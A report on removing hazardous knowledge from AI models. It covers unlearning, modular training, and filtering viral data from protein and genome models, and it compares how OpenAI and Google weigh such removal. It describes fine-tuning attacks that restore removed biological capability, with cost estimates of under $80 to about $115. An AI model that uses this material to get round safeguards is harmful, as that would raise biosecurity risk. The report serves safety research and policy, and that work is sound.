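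Later tests of TAR were less encouraging. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks, and only one raised TAR's score on hazardous knowledge by more than ten points. But their TAR models could hardly write fluently, so the researchers called the resistance unremarkable. That seems fair, since a model that can't hold a conversation is of little use to attackers or anyone else. Łucki and colleagues noted that TAR stops some kinds of fine-tuning but has no effect on others.

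Representation noising, another method meant to withstand fine-tuning, fared no better. Deeb and Roger obtained a model from its developers, tried a wide range of training settings, and recovered as much as they did when they fine-tuned the original model. A defence can withstand every attack its designers think of and still fail under other training settings. Qi and colleagues reassessed several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Che and colleagues summarise that work as agreeing with their own finding that even defences built to resist tampering are easy to undo.

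Newer methods are better at lowering hazardous-knowledge scores while preserving the model's other abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazardous-knowledge scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher general knowledge. That would help a hosted service, but RMU's main weakness was never a high score before tampering. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark covering thirteen methods, those that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions adequately show what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering the user's input. These preserve general ability but don't help once the weights are public.

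Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments show that the initial score can be misleading. At a billion parameters, the model they filtered and then treated with RMU was at first worse at predicting correct medical answers than the one trained with suppression. It looked safer by that measure, but it was much easier to retrain.

### Keeping the knowledge where it can be cut out

A third approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but steers it into a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before release. Cloud and colleagues introduced the technique, called gradient routing, in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed it further in 2025. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a set of adjustments, called a gradient, that normally applies to every weight in the model. With gradient routing, the subject of the text determines which weights may change.

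Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with small modules added to each layer, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module both contribute to its predictions. Training on virology papers always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the main network only half the time. On ordinary text, training always updates the main network and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without one. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes much of what the model learned from the virology papers.

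Their main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting modules gave almost the same results as training separate models on filtered data, with about a fifth of the computation. A developer could train one model, keep all its modules for vetted virologists and delete them for everyone else. The team also tested an unlearning method, which seemed to work until fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

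The modules were most useful when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the filter could not catch unlabelled virology, and the filtered models ended up predicting the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. The figure for the modular model was 60%. Roland and colleagues think that once labelled papers have made a module specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled ones. The 60% figure overstates how much virology knowledge remains, because in a model this small, much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is general skill with language.

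When labels were complete, a simpler design did about as well as the modules. In that design, the developer trains the main network on filtered data and then adds a small detachable adapter for each subject. The adapters lost their advantage when labels were missing and, unlike the modules, interfered with one another when several were active at once.

It is much less clear whether any of this would hold up after the weights are released. The tampering test used about half a million tokens, while EleutherAI's test of filtering used 600 times as much text. The researchers who ran the tampering test say it models a limited adversary. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could help someone do, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation. A module also can't isolate knowledge that harmful and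 useful work both depend on. Casper and colleagues raise the same doubt about filtering, citing *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by Barez and colleagues (2025), and give offensive hacking and cyber defence as an example.

Modular training also produces a separate module that the developer has to protect, which a developer that trains only a filtered model doesn't have. Each module in the main experiment had 49 million parameters, small enough to fit on a memory stick. If a vetted user leaked one, anyone with the public weights could put it back without any training.

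### Why filtering and unlearning might face different rules

The strongest reason to treat unlearning and filtering differently is that an attacker needs different data to undo them. A few examples and a few training steps are often enough to undo unlearning, and the examples don't have to contain anything hazardous. To undo filtering, an attacker needs a dataset of the missing material. Computing costs are low either way. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. For a rule-maker worried mainly about novices, the need to find that dataset could be a real barrier that unlearning doesn't provide.

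Filtering also leaves more for an outsider to inspect, though inspection doesn't prove that a model is safe. A regulator can ask what the filter discarded and check a sample of what it let through for hazardous papers. Unlearning starts with a model that was trained on those papers, so the developer's case depends on the claim that nobody can recover what the model learned from them, and one new attack can disprove that claim. Deeb and Roger say that their test can't confirm that knowledge is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different place might pass.

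A rule-maker could therefore accept filtering based on records and a tampering test with a stated budget, but require unlearning to withstand attacks chosen by people outside the company. It could be more lenient towards a hosted model, where unlearning is one safeguard among several. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested that an unlearned model should ideally still lack the knowledge when people try to extract it, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. Of the eight methods that Che and colleagues compared, only TAR came close to meeting the fine-tuning standard, and the models it produced could barely write.

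## Does filtering work for models trained on biological sequences?

Filtering makes protein and genome models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affects their other abilities. The effect does not last once the weights are public. In the most thorough study so far, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing. The missing data are also easier to get than the weapons-related text a filtered language model lacks, because most known viral sequences are in public databases.

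### What the models do and why developers publish them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of about 20 kinds. DNA is written with four letters. Developers train models on these strings much as they train language models on text. *ESM Cambrian*, which introduces a family of protein models from the biology research organisation Biohub, compares the training to filling in the blanks in a sentence. The model learns by guessing hidden amino acids. It isn't given the protein's shape or function, but it picks up some of this information from the sequences. Evolution mostly keeps mutations that leave a protein working, so the patterns in surviving sequences reflect what proteins need to work.

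Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released with Nvidia in February 2025, learned to predict the next letter in a genome by training on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new DNA sequences, and ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can design new proteins. These abilities are useful for developing vaccines and gene therapies, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, for instance by predicting which mutations would let it escape antibodies.

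Developers usually publish the weights of models trained on biological sequences. Laboratories can then adapt a model to the gene or protein they study, and the models are small enough for many universities to run. Arc also released Evo 2's code and training data so that other scientists could build on the model.

A language model can learn to refuse, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that biological models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request. A string of amino acids looks the same whether the user is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Developers can screen what people submit to a hosted tool, and in *Risky Business* the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a screening method it built for protein design software. Developers lose that option when they publish the weights, so those who want a safeguard for an open biological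 model have mostly turned to filtering.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 leave out

ESM3-open is the version of ESM3 that anyone can download for non-commercial use. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company filtered the training set for safety reasons. It removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on the US list of select agents and toxins, which covers closely regulated pathogens and poisons. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

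Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) from Evo 2's training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The Evo 2 team said it did this to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" through an openly shared model (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). Arc also said in its announcement that it had ensured Evo 2 would not give productive answers to queries about the excluded pathogens.

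Both exclusions had the intended effect on the models as released. Evo 2 was worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* recounts. Maiwald and colleagues report that ESM3-open lost much of its ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins but little of its ability with other proteins. Neither result shows what happens when someone trains the model further.

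Other developers have trained on viral data and published anyway. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral genomes, which its developers considered low-risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two other models whose training data included human pathogens, and argues that they are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not write them. That difference is real, but a model that cannot write a whole genome can still predict which mutations would benefit a virus.

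Biohub published the weights of ESMC 6B, a 6-billion-parameter protein model, in 2026. Several of the researchers behind ESM3 worked on it. *ESMC 6B hf*, the model's documentation page, justifies the release with a risk assessment and tests of abilities relevant to misuse. It does not mention removing viral data. Biohub blocks keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens only on its own website.

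### Training the same model with and without viruses

On 26 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of filtered protein models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained the models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, following the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used family of protein models. The full training set had about 50 million proteins. The team made four filtered versions of it, and each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did.

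| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

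They tested the models on three tasks. The first and simplest was the training task, filling in hidden amino acids, on proteins the models had not seen. The second was to rank mutations by how much they damage or improve a protein. The team compared each model's ranking with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The third was to predict which distant parts of a protein's chain touch once it folds.

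Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins in all three tasks, and the drop grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, the score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viruses filtered out. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. At 3 billion parameters, the filter lowered the viral mutation score by 0.124. Below 650 million parameters, the drop on this task was too small to distinguish from chance.

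The folding task showed the same pattern, but with smaller differences. Filtering lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one. Filtering hardly changed how well models of any size filled in hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins.

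Filtering out viral data removes more knowledge of viruses from larger models because they would otherwise learn more. An 8-million-parameter model learns little about viruses even when its training data include them, so a test on a small pilot model would understate how well the filter works at full size.

Even the narrowest filter was surprisingly effective. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions of hidden viral amino acids. The advantage of broad filtering grew with model size, and since it did so little damage elsewhere, a developer has few technical reasons to choose a narrow filter. The harm to science may be greater, since Black and colleagues note that weaker models could hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic.

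The effect also varied widely among virus families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline in performance at predicting viral amino acids. In the mutation task, they were the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had lowered the score. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had the most performance to remove there. Scores for some other families barely changed. A regulator who reads that a filter substantially reduces performance on viruses should therefore check which families were affected.

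### What it cost to restore the performance

Maiwald and colleagues then adversarially fine-tuned the filtered models and measured how much compute they needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The table converts this to dollars at the study's rate of $4 an hour for one data-centre GPU. It gives ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

| Model size (parameters) | Filling in hidden viral amino acids | Ranking viral mutations |
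|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The headline figure of just under $80 is the top of the range for the most expensive case, and it may overstate the cost for the viruses that matter most. The amino-acid figure at 650 million parameters is for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Pathogens on official control lists took less than half as much computing.

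The restored ability seems genuine. After the same extra training on laboratory results, a restored model and a never-filtered one scored within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations they had not seen. Restoration was incomplete on some individual experiments, and it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. That loss was at most about a tenth of the viral gap that the retraining closed, so it is unlikely to deter anyone from restoring a model.

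Larger models needed much more training to recover what filtering had removed. The team had thought they might need less data because they learn faster. Larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the second effect was stronger. The share of the original training data needed for recovery therefore grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it shrank in language models. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount of training required could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models, but the largest model in Biohub's ESMC family is currently only twice the size of the largest one they tested.

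These figures cover only computing, not the work of finding and preparing the right data or the wages of someone who knows how to do it. The team considers it reasonable to leave out data costs for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but says this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model.

The skill required may not remain much of a barrier either. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists ways AI agents could add to the danger, including by helping people remove safeguards from open biological models.

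### Tests on Evo 2

Two groups had already tried to undo the filtering in Evo 2, both using the 7-billion-parameter version. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval. The tests measure how well a model can predict the genomes of human viruses, rank the effects of mutations in them, and estimate how deadly different strains of one virus are to mice.

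Further training quickly restored some of this ability. After less than one GPU-hour, Evo 2 predicted some viral genomes as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. It also improved on closely related species that were not in the added data. It improved much less on more distant relatives, and in one case showed no significant improvement even after far more training. Its score for ranking mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 in about 29 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $115 at the rate in the AISI study.

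Wei and colleagues also found signs that the filter had removed less than it seemed to. Before any retraining, they could use Evo 2's internal activations to rank viral mutations with a score of 0.159, almost as good as after the 29 hours of retraining. The model had presumably learned something relevant from the bacteria, animals and other organisms in its training data. If so, the poor scores in the original Evo 2 tests were partly due to how researchers had tested the model, and not only to what it had failed to learn.

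The evidence on deadliness is weaker. Predictions of virulence from Evo 2's activations had a correlation of 0.46, 77% higher than the figure of about 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model not trained on DNA sequences. Llama can hardly have learned much about virulence from viral genomes, so some of Evo 2's performance probably reflects a simpler pattern in the data, which consisted of 369 records for a single virus.

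Black and colleagues got more modest results. They retrained Evo 2 on a small collection of genomes from harmful human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each step. Since DNA has four letters, random guessing scores about 4. The original Evo 2 scored 3.83 on the unseen viruses, which is almost pure guessing, and the retrained model scored 3.55, which is slightly better. A comparison model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained models was not statistically significant.

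They also tested whether the models could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59, while the original was no better than chance. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. The retrained model had not been trained on that virus, so the result suggests that it learned something general. But anyone who wanted such predictions would do better with EVEscape than with the retrained Evo 2.

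Neither group could compare its retrained model with an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, because no such model exists. Without that comparison, a score of 0.59 might mean that retraining restored everything the filter removed or only a small part of it. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a substitute, and the retrained Evo 2 came close to its score. But ESM-2 is a protein model trained on different data and is relatively weak on viruses, so this is weak evidence of full recovery. The AISI study is more informative because every filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart. It showed that retraining can close the whole gap, at least in protein models, while the Evo 2 studies could show only that retraining helped.

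### From test scores to biological danger

AISI describes filtering in protein models as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't a robust safeguard by itself. These conclusions count against using a data exclusion like Evo 2's as the main reason for publishing weights, although a filtered model is still less useful for misuse at release than an unfiltered one.

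The danger these models pose, with or without a filter, is harder to judge. All three studies measured how well models predict facts about viruses, not whether they help someone make a more harmful virus, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. Wei and colleagues call the abilities they recovered limited and "not readily exploitable". A scientist relying on predictions with a correlation of 0.16 would have a great deal of laboratory work to do. But Black and colleagues point out that someone seeking to cause harm can tolerate many failures, so a model with poor average scores could still be dangerous if it occasionally produced a workable new design. None of the three studies tested how well the retrained models design viruses.

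The AISI study also covers only one model family, and the team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, which suggests they underestimated how much capability filtering removes. They may also have overestimated how hard it is to restore that capability, since they tried only one kind of tampering and think easier ones are plausible. Models that look up related sequences while they run might need no retraining if someone supplied them with viral sequences.

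### Controlling access to the models or the data

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that if filtering isn't enough, developers could control who can use the models or who can get the data needed to retrain them. The first option means giving up open weights, at least for the most capable models, and it may not work for long. On the day it published the filtering study, AISI reported on tests of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals would be less effective.

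The second option could let developers keep publishing weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
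| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

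In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop users from taking away the weights of any model they train there. Such systems would need far more computing power than the medical ones have. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford.

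They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The proposal is partly a response to existing American oversight of risky research, which often covers only scientists with government grants and has committees apply vague standards. The board's rules would also cover privately funded work, and would specify virus families and types of data precisely enough that researchers could classify their own projects before starting. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. Restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly matters most.

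The AISI results give this approach some support. When the team removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so they seem to need data on a particular family to become good at it. Keeping such data out of circulation should therefore stop open models from gaining that ability. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that publishing weights would be less worrying if developers could rely on this.

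But the proposal applies only to newly created data. The viral genomes that Arc left out of Evo 2 would fall mostly under level 1, and they are already public, so the scheme would not make today's filters harder to undo. It could protect future laboratory data on how mutations change a virus's behaviour, which Bloomfield and colleagues assume will matter most for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If larger models get much better at this, the levels would need redrawing, and more of the relevant data would turn out to be public already. The scheme also needs every country with major biology laboratories to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

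## Do developers' safety frameworks count knowledge removal as a safeguard?

OpenAI counts knowledge removal as a possible safeguard, while Google leaves the question open. OpenAI lists data filtering and unlearning among the measures that could support releasing a model with High biological capability, but it requires neither. Google names neither method, and a filtered model could pass its review either because the model lacks a dangerous capability or because its safeguards are good enough. Neither company states how hard removed knowledge must be to restore before the company may publish a model's weights.

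### What the current texts contain

OpenAI has two documents in force. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the company's own rules. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google published version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025 and 3.0 in September 2025.

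| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name filtering or unlearning? | Both | Neither, in its section on safety mitigations | Neither |
| Is removal required? | No, it is an example | No | No |
| Where would removal count? | Listed as a safeguard, but could also lower the capability rating | Not specified | Not specified, could enter at either stage |
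| What does it provide for open weights? | Release can require a new review, with fine-tuning as part of the tests | Safeguards should suit the way OpenAI releases the model | Google may waive its security level if the benefits of release outweigh the risks |

Two companies are too few to represent the dozen that Bengio and colleagues counted, especially when their answers differ. But both borrow from other developers. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria for which dangers to track, and it compares two of its internal reports to Anthropic's.

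OpenAI's newer document adds a requirement that the company record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which "the justification may no longer hold". For a filtered model, an obvious condition would be that someone publishes a good dataset of the missing material. OpenAI could respond by adding a classifier if it hosted the model, but it could do little if the weights were already public.

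The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the older Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries.

### Where OpenAI puts removal

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "Unlearning or training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge" under the claim that users cannot elicit the dangerous capability. OpenAI warns that the list is illustrative and that many of the techniques need further research. A team could therefore propose filtering as part of its case for a release, but the framework doesn't require it, and reviewers don't have to accept it as sufficient.

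The checks OpenAI suggests for this claim suit refusals better than removal, because most of them involve looking for prompts that get past a refusal. They include red-teaming (in which people or programs attack the model), counts of jailbreaks from earlier deployments, and results from public bounties and benchmarks. OpenAI comes closest to measuring tamper resistance when it says red-teamers should record their success relative to the resources they used. An evaluator could apply that to the compute, data and skill needed to retrain a filtered model, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much would be enough.

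OpenAI also lists releasing weights in the appendix, under the separate claim that only trustworthy people have access. It groups this with usage limits and fine-tuning access, as something it can offer to some users and not others. That would fit giving a vetted laboratory a copy of the model, but not offering a public download.

OpenAI has a reason not to make removal its default. The company expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science, including from the capabilities it tracks as dangerous (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). According to the framework's change log, "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". On a hosted service, classifiers and vetted access can let a vaccine researcher use knowledge that other users can't reach, whereas removal takes it away from everyone. This argument is weaker for open weights, because the developer can't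 enforce either safeguard once people have downloaded the model.

In the change log, OpenAI also calls rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and version 2 replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. Research on unlearning supports the change, because models that scored low after unlearning often still had knowledge that brief fine-tuning brought back.

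Filtering is harder to fit into the new approach because a developer can't switch it off and test the model without it. The model's low score on the capability test is also the most direct evidence that the filter worked. That score could be enough to clear the model if OpenAI treats filtering as a limit on capability, but OpenAI warns in its change log against relying on the score if filtering is treated as a safeguard.

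### A filtered model in OpenAI's procedure

Suppose OpenAI trained a frontier model on filtered data and planned to publish the weights. OpenAI's framework would apply because it covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally. The review would begin with automated tests. For biology, these cover the stages from the first idea for a weapon to the weapon's release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Because the weights would be public, the testers should also fine-tune the model, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much or on what data.

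The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the filter has worked, the scores will be low, and the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It may also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. A filtered model would be a good candidate, because participants in a laboratory study could look up the facts the model lacks and ask it to explain them. This would show whether the missing knowledge makes much difference in practice.

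OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability out of caution, and the same caution would naturally apply to a filtered model that might be easy to retrain.

A rating below High would also affect later models. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from such a model, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in capability. This is sensible if the original model is weak, but if it is a strong model that was trained without certain documents, fine-tuning it on new biology papers could itself be a reason to expect a jump.

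If the group decided that the filtered model was High, OpenAI would have to write a Safeguards Report. The report describes each way the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI chooses how to test each safeguard and how effective the safeguard must be, but it doesn't publish the required levels in the framework.

In principle, a developer could base its whole case on filtering. OpenAI requires a developer to address every plausible known route to severe harm, but allows a single kind of claim to cover them all. The experiments have already shown that filtering leaves two routes open: retraining the model on the missing material and supplying that material in the prompt. To rely on filtering alone, OpenAI would have to argue that a novice couldn't find the material or couldn't do enough with it. That argument would depend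 at least as much on evidence about people and available data as on tests of the model.

A High model also has to meet OpenAI's security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights and requires strict limits on access, strong authentication and constant monitoring. It is hard to see how a developer could do all this for weights it also posts online, and the framework has no explicit exception for open releases. The OpenAI governance document refers to protecting "unreleased model weights", so the company may not intend these rules to cover weights it chooses to publish. A rating below High avoids the problem, so a developer planning an open release has a strong reason to present filtering as a limit on capability, even though OpenAI lists it as a safeguard.

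After reviewing a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards, but it can't block a release. The chief executive or their appointee decides whether to go ahead and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, but for open weights it would have to do so before anyone downloaded them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. This matters especially for knowledge removal, because experiments differ widely on how much retraining a filter withstands. Outsiders can't tell from the framework what result OpenAI would consider good enough.

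### Where filtering would enter Google's procedure

Google's framework sets a critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if its help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower "tracked capability level" for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. A filtered model has to stay below both levels to avoid further review.

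The review begins with an "inherent risk assessment", which considers what a model could contribute to harm "without appropriate mitigations". How this applies to filtering isn't obvious. If a filter is a mitigation, Google should assess the model as though it had learned the removed material, but no such model exists unless Google trains one. If the filter is part of how Google built the model, Google should assess the model as it is.

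Google's reason for clearing models below both levels supports assessing the model as it is. The company considers the risk acceptable because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. That would be true of a model that lacked those capabilities because of successful filtering. Filtering could therefore allow a model to pass the review, even though the framework never mentions filtering. The framework would not require Google to assess the remaining risk, or to explain why the model lacked the capability or how easily someone could restore it.

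Much would therefore depend on the initial tests. Google gives the model tools, extra computing power and "other augmentations" to approximate the systems people are likely to build with it. These augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't mention it here or link the choice of tests to whether the weights will be public. In a note on a different risk, that models could speed up AI research, Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing them. That would be a good reason to fine-tune a filtered model during testing.

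Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next round of tests. This buffer suits a model that Google is gradually improving better than a filtered model that anyone can download, because someone with the right dataset could suddenly increase the downloaded model's capabilities, and Google might never know.

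An open model might not get the full review. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and later versions if their capabilities have increased enough to undermine the case for release. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't list publishing the weights as a reason to reassess a model that is already available as a hosted service. A small open model could also fall outside Google's definition of frontier models, which covers those whose general capabilities are close to or above those of its other models. Google says only that it "may" apply a lighter check to models outside that definition.

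If a model reaches one of the levels, Google has to develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It says these safeguards "may include" safety post-training, monitoring, action against accounts, patching jailbreaks, checks on users' identity and bug bounties. Data filtering isn't listed, but "may include" leaves room for other safeguards, and filtering would fit Google's statement that it applies mitigations during training and sometimes before a model reaches a threshold. The only review of training data that Google mentions is a security check for signs of tampering, which wouldn't remove hazardous knowledge.

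Evidence about retraining would matter at this stage, because Google considers how likely people are to get around or disable its safeguards. For a model at the critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. It then needs approval from "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify, before it can release the model.

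### How Google weighs the benefits of open weights

Google treats open weights mainly as a security matter. For a model at the critical level for biological and chemical weapons, it recommends protecting the weights against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google can still approve a model without that protection if it decides that its existing security is adequate or that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

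This clause waives only the security requirement. Google must still find that its other safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of an outside release to an acceptable level. Most of the safeguards it lists stop working when people run the model themselves. Safety post-training stays with the weights, but Google warns that releasing them may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Filtering would be the obvious way to fill this gap because it leaves no trained behaviour to remove, although people could still add the missing knowledge.

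Google doesn't explain how it would weigh the benefits against the risks, list which benefits count, or promise to publish the result. It says that safeguards in general should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". But it argues that defences against some of these weapons are so hard to build that a leak of the weights "could be highly damaging". Weights that Google published itself could do the same damage, so only very large benefits could justify releasing an unfiltered model at this level.

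A filter would lower the risk to the extent that people found its effects hard to reverse, but it would also lower the benefit for virologists and others who need the missing knowledge. The experiments on small models suggest that the loss would be slight for most other users.

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework for open-weight models recommends more conservative warning levels, but Google does not mention any extra safety margin for models whose weights it plans to publish.

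### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, because OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm. Before any adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI says it will share information to show this.

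The provision could let OpenAI treat an otherwise inadequate data filter as sufficient because a rival's model is less protected. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can give novices dangerous help, protected only by refusal training that people can easily remove. OpenAI has an equally capable model trained on filtered data, but someone could restore the missing knowledge by retraining it with moderate effort. Under its ordinary standard, OpenAI might decide not to release the weights. Under the provision, it could argue that an attacker would use the rival's model instead, and that its own is better protected because an attacker would have to retrain it first.

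The argument would be weaker if the rival offered its model only as a hosted service, because the rival could later add safeguards or withdraw the model, while copies of OpenAI's weights would remain in circulation. Even if both models were open, OpenAI's could still add to the risk if it were cheaper to run or better at explaining laboratory problems. OpenAI would also need to show that its safeguards were more protective than the rival's, but researchers have no agreed measure of tamper resistance.

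Rivals can influence a decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this provision. In its ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already posed by other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't attach the same four conditions to that judgement. Poorly protected rival models could therefore make a filter look sufficient without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

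Google makes a similar allowance with fewer conditions. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google doesn't commit to announcing when it releases a model on these grounds, or to staying more protective than its competitors.

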